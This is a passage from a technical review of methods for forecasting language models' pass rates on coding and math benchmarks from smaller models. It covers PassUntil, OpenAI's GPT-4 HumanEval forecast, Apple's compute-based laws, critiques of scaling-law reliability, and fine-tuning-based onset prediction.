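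On five of the eight tasks, pass rates grew faster than the exponential law predicts. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded, even with up to 100,000 attempts at each of 20 questions, so Hu and colleagues had too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

They distinguish three shapes on a plot of log(−log(pass rate)) against the logarithm of size, where the curve falls as the pass rate rises. A straight line means growth follows the law. A convex curve, which falls less and less steeply, means growth is slower than the law predicts. A concave curve, which falls more and more steeply, means growth is faster than predicted, which they call "accelerated emergence".

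The table shows an invented example of each shape.

| Model size | Slowing growth | Growth that follows the law | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 5% | 8% | 17% |
| 64 | 11% | 29% | 67% |

The first two models have the same pass rates in every column, so it would be impossible to tell from them which pattern the larger models would follow. All three patterns would also look like smooth growth with PassUntil. Detecting small pass rates therefore solves only part of the forecasting problem.

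### Why growth might slow down or speed up

A common explanation for emergent abilities is that a model must get every step of a multi-step task right. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the exponential law, this requirement makes the pass rate grow more slowly than the law predicts.

The pass rate for the whole task is the product of the pass rates for its steps. If step i has a pass rate of exp(−cᵢN^−αᵢ), then for the whole task

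−log(pass rate) = c₁N^−α₁ + c₂N^−α₂ + …

Steps with a large exponent α improve quickly, so their terms soon become small. The slowest steps then account for most of the remaining failures and slow further growth. For example, the sum 8N^−1 + 2N^−0.25 falls from 10 to 1.5 as N goes from 1 to 16, and then to 0.53 as N goes from 16 to 256. The first 16-fold increase divides the sum by 6.7, and the second by only 2.8. If all steps had the same exponent, the line would stay straight.

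An ordinary plot can still show an apparent jump, because small improvements in each step multiply over a long chain. The theorem shows only that if every step follows the law, having several steps can't explain growth faster than the law.

Hu and colleagues propose a different explanation for the acceleration. A network may contain several circuits, or groups of connected parts, that can each solve the task differently. If the most successful circuit determines the pass rate, the curve follows whichever circuit's line is lowest at each size. The lowest of several straight lines always forms a concave curve, because steeper lines drop below flatter ones as size increases.

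Suppose −log(pass rate) is 8N^−0.1 for one circuit and 40N^−1 for another, where N is model size. The first circuit is better up to a size of about 6, and the second is better above that. Someone who tested only models below this size would see the pass rate grow slowly and predict 0.6% at a size of 100, but the second circuit would bring it to 67%.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Hu and colleagues fitted a curve based on two circuits to their results and found that it matched better than a straight line. But the curve had four adjustable numbers instead of two, and there were at most seven models to fit, so a better match was likely anyway. They call their validation superficial, and they didn't look for the circuits inside the networks or use this curve to forecast a larger model.

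Some later evidence makes the idea more plausible. Baherwani and colleagues found that models suddenly learned to continue repeated sequences when they learned which earlier tokens to attend to. One of the five accelerating tasks, repeating a list of items, requires much the same skill.

It's unclear which of these effects matters more for programming. A program usually needs several correct steps, which would slow growth, but there are often several ways to write it, which could speed it up. On HumanEval, average pass rates stayed close to the law at the sizes Hu and colleagues tested.

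### Lucky passes and guessing

Very low pass rates can reflect luck instead of ability. In the film task, some titles are common words such as "it", and any answer containing the title counted as correct. Large and small models passed these questions at similar rates, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 questions. Unit tests can also accept wrong programs, as they did with GPT-Neo. If a model passes once in 10,000 attempts, researchers would need to read the passing programs to be sure they solve the problem.

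PassUntil also works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time. Distinguishing 25.01% from 25% with reasonable confidence would take about 75 million answers, while distinguishing 0.01% from zero would take only about 30,000. This is a smaller problem for programming, where random text almost never passes the tests.

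### Later tests and cheaper sampling

A later comparison by Xu and colleagues at ByteDance included code and much larger models. They used eight models with up to 12 billion parameters to forecast the scores of one with 70 billion. One method, modelled on the work of Hu and colleagues and OpenAI, forecast pass rates using 100 attempts per problem. On MBPP, the beginner-level Python benchmark, its forecast was off by 7.3 percentage points. A simpler curve fitted to ordinary scores was off by 1.8 points, though the two methods forecast slightly different measures.

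This is evidence against using pass-rate curves to extrapolate far, but it isn't a full test of PassUntil. Xu and colleagues used far fewer attempts and apparently fitted one curve per benchmark. Their target model also had about 27 times the training compute of the largest model used for fitting, compared with 2.5 times in the original experiment. They say that problem-by-problem methods such as PassUntil tend to be more reliable than their own when the target has only about 10 billion parameters.

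Forecasts in mathematics also depended on how far the target model was from the models used in the fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* used smaller and less trained Pythia models to predict the results of the largest one, with 12 billion parameters. On GSM8K's math word problems, predictions from training compute were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the error in −log(pass rate) was about 10% for a single attempt, which would turn a true pass rate of 5% into a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

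The same study partly supports the use of loss for hard problems. The fitted relationship between pass rates and the probability of the reference solutions stayed almost the same when the researchers used only models with as little as a 100,000th of the target's compute. On MATH, a harder set of problems, one of the relationship's constants was stable over only about a hundredfold range of compute. Forecasts based on loss were no more accurate overall than those based on compute.

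Cost is a serious obstacle to wider use. Testing one model on HumanEval with the full 10,000 attempts per problem would require generating 1.64 million programs. That is feasible for short functions and small models, but a coding agent may work on a single task for hours. Even at one dollar per attempt, 10,000 attempts at one task would cost $10,000.

Researchers can reduce the number of attempts they need by using most of them on hard problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, always give the next attempt to one of the problems that currently look hardest. They use the results to estimate how success probabilities are distributed across the benchmark. With 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted success rates over many attempts more accurately than earlier methods did, when checked against results from 10,000 attempts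 per problem. Their method predicts how one model will perform with more attempts, not how a larger model will perform. It could still reduce the attempts needed to estimate small pass rates, if the assumed distribution fits the hardest problems well.

More efficient sampling won't help if no small model ever succeeds. Xu and colleagues found problems that none of their small models solved in 100 attempts, and left them out when fitting their curves. They note that a larger model might still solve these problems, but that the small models' results can't show how large it would have to be.

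## Predicting a large model's pass rate from smaller ones

Forecasting is easier when the smaller models already solve some of the problems. Researchers can then measure each model's pass rate with a reasonable number of attempts, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a larger model. Hu and colleagues did this with PassUntil over a small increase in model size, and others have tried it with much larger models.

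Researchers sometimes use a back-test, in which they train all the models first, fit the curve without the largest, and then check how close the curve comes to the largest model's score. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made before that score exists, because they can see the score while they choose a formula. A curve fitted to every model, including the largest, is not a forecast. Austin and colleagues called the share of MBPP problems that a model solves at least once "quite predictable" from its size, but they were describing a trend across all their models, with none held out.

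### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known real forecast of programming ability. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company recorded predictions of its pass rates on HumanEval, using only information available before training began. None of the smaller models behind the forecast had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted them with

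−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^−k

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and E is the average over a group of problems. (Here k is an exponent, not a number of attempts.) This is the exponential law from the argument about metrics, with compute in place of model size.

The formula averages the logarithms of the pass rates, and the average pass rate can't be calculated from that result. Even an accurate forecast therefore doesn't give the score people usually quote. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval as a whole, and the technical report doesn't forecast that figure.

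Averaging logarithms also rules out any problem that some model never solves, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. Sorting helps because the exponential law works best for problems of similar difficulty.

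The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one for which OpenAI published a graph. It was almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but when nearly every pass rate is close to 100%, a few bad results greatly change the average of −log(pass rate). Suppose a group has 25 problems, each with a pass rate of 99%. If one of them falls to 50%, the average pass rate drops only to 97%, but the average of −log(pass rate) almost quadruples.

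OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse as models grow. The smooth curve describes a group of about 25 problems, and performance on some of them may be falling. The GPT-4 technical report also gives an example outside programming. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

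A thousandfold extrapolation in compute is impressive because a small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the forecast the further it extends. Suppose a curve is exactly right at the largest of the small models, but its exponent is off by 0.05, and the target model's true pass rate is 50%. If the target used a thousand times as much compute as that small model, the forecast would be 38% or 61%, depending on the direction of the error. If it used seven times as much, the forecast would be 47% or 53%.

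This is good evidence that pass rates on many short programming problems can be predicted well in advance, but much weaker evidence about whether abilities appear suddenly. The 15 excluded problems were the ones on which small models did worst, so they were also the most likely to show a jump. OpenAI wrote that it expected the same law to hold for these problems but could not check because their pass rates were too low to estimate.

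### Apple's forecast from compute alone

Researchers at Apple tested a similar law on published data. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. For the main forecasts, they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, so that data and size grew together. They then fitted

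−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the score on a whole benchmark. Unlike OpenAI, they took the logarithm of the average score, so the formula gives the usual benchmark figure directly.

They fitted the law to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations (models of up to roughly 7 billion parameters at this ratio) and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison, they fitted a more flexible curve that can bend once and has six adjustable constants instead of two. The table gives the average error on the held-out runs, in percentage points and as a share of the true score.

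| Benchmark | Two-constant law | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.7 points (5%) | 2.9 points (8%) |
| LBPP, a newer Python benchmark | 1.5 points (13%) | 0.7 points (7%) |
| GSM8K, math word problems | 5.6 points (10%) | 8.1 points (14%) |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points (4.7%) | 2.5 points (5.0%) |

An average error of 1.7 points on HumanEval is small enough to be useful. The error on LBPP is smaller in points but large relative to the score. Dividing the error in points by the relative error suggests that the held-out models solved only about 11% of LBPP problems, compared with about a third of HumanEval. The flexible curve halved the error on LBPP but increased it on HumanEval, and nobody could have known beforehand which formula to trust for which benchmark.

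Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such low scores varied too much. Chance is practically zero on a programming test, so they dropped the models that solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The law therefore describes how scores grow above that threshold, and can't show at what point models begin to solve problems or how suddenly they do. For LBPP, the curve was also fitted to a narrow range of scores, presumably from 5% to around 10%.

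The law also holds only for a given mixture of training data. The researchers trained a second set of models at 44 compute budgets on C4, which is ordinary web text. These models performed at chance on code and mathematics, even when trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, but their scores on eight other benchmarks still followed the law. A forecast from compute is therefore unreliable if the larger model's data contains a different share of code.

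### When size and data grow at different rates

Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. For those cases, Krajewski and colleagues separated the two:

−log(Q) = A / N^α + B / D^β

This formula resembles the one for loss in *Scaling Laws for Code*, but it omits the constant on the assumption that a model with unlimited size and data would solve every problem. The fit excluded the runs that used the most compute and those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. On the excluded runs, the formula's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points across benchmarks.

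*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* uses a similar formula for mathematics and derives how much an imbalance between size and data reduces performance. If the exponents for size and data are both 0.3, a model with ten times the ideal number of parameters for its compute budget and a tenth of the ideal data performs like a well-balanced model trained with 23% of the compute. If the small models were well balanced and the large one is not, a forecast from compute alone will be too high.

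### Forecasts for many attempts

HumanEval scores rise when a model gets more attempts, and Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to cover this:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Here Q is pass@k and k is again the number of attempts. For a fixed amount of compute, the formula is a straight line in log k, so −log(pass@k) falls as a power of k. The last term lets the slope of that line depend on compute. The slope was steeper for the Apple models with more compute, so extra attempts helped them more.

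The published Codex scores show the same pattern. Going from 1 to 100 attempts cuts −log(pass@k) by 37% for the 12-million-parameter model, 50% for the 300-million-parameter model and 74% for the 12-billion-parameter model. These models came from a different company and varied only in size, so the pattern isn't limited to Apple's experiments.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models with up to 32 attempts per problem, then tested it on larger models with more attempts. The forecasts were fairly accurate, with an average error of 2.8 points, or 8% of the true score, even though this test is harder than the single-attempt forecast because it extrapolates in both model size and number of attempts.

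If larger models gain more from extra attempts, pass@100 must rise faster with compute than pass@1, at least on the scale of −log(pass@k). *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* reports results consistent with this for Pythia models on GSM8K, where the fitted exponent for compute rose from 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts increased to 10,000. A forecast for one number of attempts therefore can't simply be reused for another.

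### Forecasting through loss

Many researchers forecast whole benchmark scores in two stages, much as Hu and colleagues did for their hardest problems. They first predict a larger model's loss from its compute, then use a second curve to convert the loss into a score. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's unpublished code with high accuracy, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This was a ten times larger extrapolation in compute than the one it made for pass rates.

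The second stage seems to be where accuracy is lost. Krajewski and colleagues compared four methods on the same models.

| Method | Average error | Error relative to the score | Share of variation explained in the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, two-constant law | 1.5 points | 2.0% | 98.6% |
| Direct, flexible curve | 2.0 points | 2.7% | 99.3% |
| Through loss, straight line | 4.4 points | 6.7% | 94.3% |
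| Through loss, S-shaped curve | 4.7 points | 6.4% | 97.4% |

They attribute the larger errors to compounding, since a small error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. A closer fit also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Of the two direct methods, the flexible curve fit the smaller models more closely but predicted the larger ones less accurately.

This comparison probably includes no programming test. The paper describes the figures as averages over all twelve benchmarks, but the errors of both direct methods instead match the averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). The comparison is therefore good evidence against two-stage forecasts for multiple-choice tests, but little evidence about pass rates. In the Pythia experiments, which did use pass rates, neither approach was clearly better.

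### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The Pythia study is the most systematic test of how far ahead pass rates can be predicted, although it covers mathematics, not code. Its forecasts from compute were reliable only within about two orders of magnitude of the target model's compute, and the formula's constants kept shifting until the fit included models within that range. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the range shrank to about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Treating model size and training data as separate variables, instead of combining them as compute, fit the smaller models more closely but hardly improved the forecast.

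The formulas also imply different maximum pass rates. Both include a constant for failures that no amount of training would remove. For the smallest number of attempts on GSM8K, this constant is about 2 in the compute formula, which, taken literally, limits the pass rate of such models to 14%. It is 3.87 in the formula with size and data, which limits the pass rate to 2%. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, though with several worked examples in its prompt and some GSM8K training problems in its data. The constants describe one model family with one training recipe, and even for that family the data don't determine them precisely.

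OpenAI's forecast spanned a factor of 1,000, ten times the limit in the Pythia study. The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI grouped its problems by difficulty and had spent much of the GPT-4 project making training behave consistently at different scales, while the Pythia researchers fitted one curve to 128 randomly chosen problems per benchmark. They suggest testing whether grouping would improve their forecasts.

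### An exercise with the Codex scores

The Codex models show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of formula. If only the four smallest existed, a forecaster would have models with 12 to 85 million parameters and HumanEval scores of 2.00%, 3.21%, 5.06% and 8.22%. From these, the forecaster would have to predict the score of the model with 12 billion parameters, which is 141 times the size of the largest of the four. All eight models processed the same amount of code, so training the 12-billion-parameter model also took about 141 times as much compute.

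A straight line fitted to pass rate against the logarithm of model size rises by 7.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, giving a predicted pass rate of 24% at 12 billion. The exponential law, fitted to log(−log(pass rate)), has an exponent of 0.23 and gives a prediction of 45%. The actual pass rate was 28.8%.

The four scores gave no sign that the exponential law would forecast worse than the straight line. The exponential law fit all four to within 0.3 points, while the straight line missed by up to 0.6 points. But the exponential law's forecast missed the target by 16 points, and the straight line's missed by 5.

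The table repeats the exercise with more models and with 100 attempts per problem.

| Score to predict | Models used for the fit | Exponential law | Line in log size | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 12 to 85 million | 45% | 24% | 28.8% |
| pass@1 | 12 million to 2.5 billion | 33% | 27% | 28.8% |
| pass@1 | 42 million to 2.5 billion | 31% | 28% | 28.8% |
| pass@100 | 12 to 85 million | 64% | 56% | 72.3% |

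With all seven smaller models, the target is only 4.8 times the size of the largest, and the forecasts are much closer together. The third row leaves out the two models that scored below 5%, as Krajewski and colleagues did with their weak models. This reduces the exponential law's error to 2.2 points, similar to the 1.7 points in Apple's back-test. On the scale of this law, the smallest Codex models improved faster with size than the larger ones, so including them makes the curve too steep.

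For pass@100, both forecasts are too low, but the exponential law comes closer than the straight line. Choosing the straight line because it better predicted single-attempt scores would therefore have given the worse forecast, even though the eight models and 164 problems are the same.

Measurement noise adds to the uncertainty. If the model with 85 million parameters had scored 7.5% instead of 8.2%, a difference of about one problem, the exponential forecast for the model with 12 billion would have fallen from 45% to 41%. Although the Codex scores rise about as smoothly as any in the literature on code models, with no jump, a careful researcher using the four smallest models could have predicted a pass rate anywhere from a quarter to almost half for the 12-billion-parameter model.

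### Why some researchers find forecasts unreliable

Other studies are much less optimistic than Apple's. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

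The trends could also change with details of the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and described three whose trends differed. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a reading test, one collection of training data looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they used code in 100 programming languages.

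Part of the disagreement is about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted tasks with a flat stretch followed by a steep rise as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate. Apple's law produces an S-shaped curve, so it can fit some tasks that fail the straight-line test. Apple's researchers also forecast from compute, so they didn't have to choose a text for measuring loss. But they chose twelve popular benchmarks and excluded scores near chance, which removed some of the irregular cases that Lourie and colleagues counted.

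The figure of 39% doesn't transfer directly to programming. As *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* points out, none of the 46 tasks was generative, meaning that none scored answers the model had composed itself. Multiple-choice tests have a particular difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

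"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" examined how the probabilities that five model families gave to answers became scores on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. Comparing that probability with those of the wrong options reduced the share to about 40%, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

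Accuracy is hard to predict because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, so it answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the correct option has doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers would also have to predict the probabilities of specific wrong options to predict accuracy.

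One reason to expect pass rates to be easier to forecast than multiple-choice accuracy is that they don't involve a fixed list of wrong options. If a model samples tokens according to their probabilities, its pass rate is the total probability of all correct programs, regardless of how the rest is divided among the wrong ones. The advantage shrinks if the model always picks its most likely token, because a slightly more likely wrong token then determines the outcome, much as a wrong option does in a multiple-choice question.

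### Attempts to improve forecasts in 2026

Lourie, who led the sceptical 2025 paper, has since found with Cho and other colleagues that poor training settings explain some failures to predict loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They saw no power law for loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size. The power law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

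Small models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This could make the forecast for a large model too optimistic. If small models are tuned less well than larger ones, they will look worse than they should, and the curve will be too steep. The study measured loss, not pass rates. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the settings are good.

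*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network trained to predict a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. This approach might help because no single formula in the Codex exercise was best for both pass@1 and pass@100.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* looks for a better early signal than average loss. The researchers give a model an expert's written solution and record how the model's predictions at each token compare with what the expert wrote. They give more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model is uncertain. In forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute, this roughly halved the error of existing methods. The forecasts used the early stages of a training run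 to predict how the same model would perform after more training, not how a larger model would perform.

For the programming result in that paper, the researchers predicted how 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters would rank on USACO, a set of olympiad programming problems, without using any USACO scores. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.78, compared with 0.25 when models were ranked by loss on web text. This could help a developer choose between models, but even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model will solve 20% of the problems or 60%.

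OpenAI's forecast would be hard to repeat meaningfully on HumanEval with today's leading models. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, these models score at least 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, and most of the remaining errors come from faults in the benchmarks. A forecast of 97% for the next model would almost certainly be close, whatever method produced it.

Low scores from small models become a problem again on harder tests. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used smaller models from the Delphi family to predict the GSM8K score of the largest, which was 25.9%. An ordinary curve gave a prediction 12 points too low, even though the fit included models with a tenth of the largest model's compute. Predictions for Pythia had worked across a hundredfold gap in compute, but nearly all the smaller Delphi models scored close to zero, so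 the curve had almost no trend to extend.

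## Predicting when an absent ability will appear

Forecasting is hardest when every available model performs at chance, without even the faint trend seen in the smaller Delphi models. Snell and colleagues tried to predict how much better a model must be before its scores start to rise. They fine-tuned the weak models on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without fine-tuning.

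### How fine-tuning moves the onset

The study used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It took several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from each training run to get models with many different levels of pre-training loss. It tested each checkpoint with a few-shot prompt, which contains a handful of worked examples, and again after fine-tuning the checkpoint on the task.

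On MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data raised that loss further. Checkpoints of different sizes but equal loss behaved alike, so the researchers used loss instead of parameter count to mark where scores began to rise.

*Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) also found this shift, in a wider range of models from several developers, all from before November 2023. With an ordinary prompt, the onset on MMLU came at about 10^22 operations of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, it came at about 6 × 10^20, roughly a seventeenth as much.

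### The onset law

Snell and colleagues describe a model's score with

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training loss and E is the onset. As long as L is above E, the maximum is zero and the score stays at B, the level of guessing. Once L falls below E, the score rises in a straight line, and A is the number of points gained for each unit of loss.

The onset depends on D, here the number of fine-tuning examples:

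E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C (which is not compute here) describe how quickly more data moves the onset towards weaker models. The researchers fit all the constants together to the scores of the fine-tuned checkpoints, giving more weight to those with little fine-tuning data. They then set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt, such as 5 for MMLU, and read off E. This treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on five examples. Setting D somewhat higher or lower gave similar forecasts.

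Suppose the onset is at a loss of 2.0 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and at 1.9 after 100. The law then predicts an onset for a five-example prompt at 1.77 if α is 1 and at 1.83 if α is 2. Fine-tuning on only two amounts of data therefore isn't enough to make a forecast, and the smallest amounts are especially useful because they are closest to the few-shot case.

Fine-tuning can also raise scores without giving a model the ability. On GSM8K, a model that always gave the most common answer in the training set would be right 2.6% of the time. The researchers added a constant that raises the flat part of the curve for fine-tuned models, so that such gains aren't mistaken for the ability appearing.

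### Tests on four benchmarks

They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used all three sizes to find the true onset. None of the four benchmarks involves programming. One of them, CoLA, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The losses in the table are in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms.

| Benchmark | Predicted onset | True onset | Error | 90% range of the forecast | Lead in compute |
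|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |

All four errors are below 0.1 nats, the limit the researchers set for a successful forecast. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower typically gives the correct token a probability about 10% higher. This is a meaningful difference, equal to the whole gap in loss between Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. The stated uncertainty was also too narrow, since on MMLU and CoLA the true onset fell outside the range that was supposed to contain it with 90% probability.

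The last column comes from further tests, in which the researchers removed the strongest checkpoints one by one until the forecasts failed. It shows how many times more compute the first model past the onset used than the strongest checkpoint in a successful fit. The GSM8K figure is on the high side because it counts a success that followed a narrow failure. Without that success, it would be about 1.3 times. Even 4.3 times is far less than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, although OpenAI's smaller models could already solve the problems used in that forecast.

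The fits are also sensitive to small changes in the data used. The researchers drew two random samples for each amount of fine-tuning data. On CommonsenseQA, using only one of them gave an error of 0.035 nats, and using only the other gave 1.557. On MMLU, removing three checkpoints instead of two raised the error from 0.076 to 0.664 nats. The uncertainty range didn't show how far off the fit was, since nearly all of it lay at least 0.5 nats from the true onset. Someone making a real forecast would have no true onset to compare with, and might not notice the error.

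### A forecast for contest problems

Snell and colleagues then applied the law to APPS, the collection of practice and contest problems, using LLaMA 2. With two worked examples in the prompt and one attempt per problem, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. On a test of 5,000 problems, that is two solutions for each of the smaller models and eight for the largest.

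Fine-tuning on APPS moved the onset to weaker models here too. The law predicted that, without fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS problems at a loss of 1.361, compared with 1.5 for the 70-billion-parameter model. To convert the predicted loss into a model size, the researchers read the losses of four LLaMA 2 models off a published graph and fitted a power law plus a constant to them. The most likely onset was about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a range of 225 to 830 billion.

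The true uncertainty is probably larger than either range. An error of 0.1 nats, small enough to count as a success on the other benchmarks, could put the onset anywhere from roughly 110 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The fit also used only three models, whereas the main tests used at least six checkpoints. When Snell and colleagues repeated those tests with three checkpoints, 8 of 12 forecasts came within 0.1 nats. A model with 325 billion parameters would also need 4.6 times the training compute of the largest LLaMA 2 model, which is slightly more than the largest increase in compute over which a forecast had previously succeeded.

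No one has properly tested the forecast. That would require a much larger model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens as LLaMA 2, and developers rarely reuse old training data for a model that costs many times as much. Meta chose new training data for Llama 3, partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out. A large Llama 3 model that solved APPS problems would therefore neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

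### The same models with more code

Much smaller models could already solve APPS problems when the forecast came out. Meta had trained LLaMA 2 on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, *Code Llama*, 2023). The original models were trained on only 80 billion tokens of code, or 4% of their training data. The table shows the share of APPS problems that the new models solved within five attempts, without fine-tuning on APPS.

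| Parameters | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 13 billion | 23.7% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 34 billion | 32.8% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

Five attempts can at most multiply the chance of success by five. The smallest Code Llama model must therefore have had a single-attempt pass rate of at least about 2.2% on introductory problems, 0.4% on interview problems and 0.16% on competition problems. The last figure equals the score of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on all levels together. The predicted onset was at 46 times the size of the smallest Code Llama model and about 37 times its total training compute.

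This doesn't contradict the forecast, which was for models trained on LLaMA 2's mixture of data. Snell and colleagues say that LLaMA 2 may do badly at code because Meta reportedly didn't optimise the data for it. But it shows that a figure such as 325 billion parameters is a poor guide to programming ability in general. A policymaker who took it as the size at which language models learn to solve contest problems would have been wrong even before the forecast was published.

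Researchers can use the law to detect some effects of training data. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture that included an additional collection of code, and its 3-billion-parameter checkpoints also performed at chance on MMLU. From these checkpoints, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version would reach the onset at a higher loss than the first, with both losses measured on the same web text. A developer could use such a comparison to choose a dataset before paying to train a large model, but would have to fine-tune checkpoints trained on each candidate.

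Changes in training recipes have had large effects elsewhere too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same training compute. The difference disappeared after they fine-tuned all the models on the same task data. They conclude that the newer models scored higher mostly because they had seen more material resembling the tests. A forecast based on compute and the older models would have placed the onset of these abilities too late.

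Expressing the onset as a loss value may not remove this problem. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* that loss-like measures track performance well across model sizes, but that it is unclear how well they predict performance among models of the same size. If two models have the same loss but only one has learned the ability, no single loss threshold can be correct for both.

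### From contest problems to SWE-bench

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, extends the method to the bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on varying amounts of data. Fine-tuning raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%. The fitted law explained 95% of the variation in the Llama scores, with a typical error of about 2.2, and 99% in the Qwen scores, with a typical error of about 1.0.

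The abstract presents this as a way to predict larger models, but the reported fits describe only the two small ones. A good fit shows that the formula can reproduce how scores rise with fine-tuning data, but not that it correctly converts less data into a better model, which is the step that produces the forecast. The formula has at least five adjustable constants, so a close match to a smooth set of scores is weak evidence for it.

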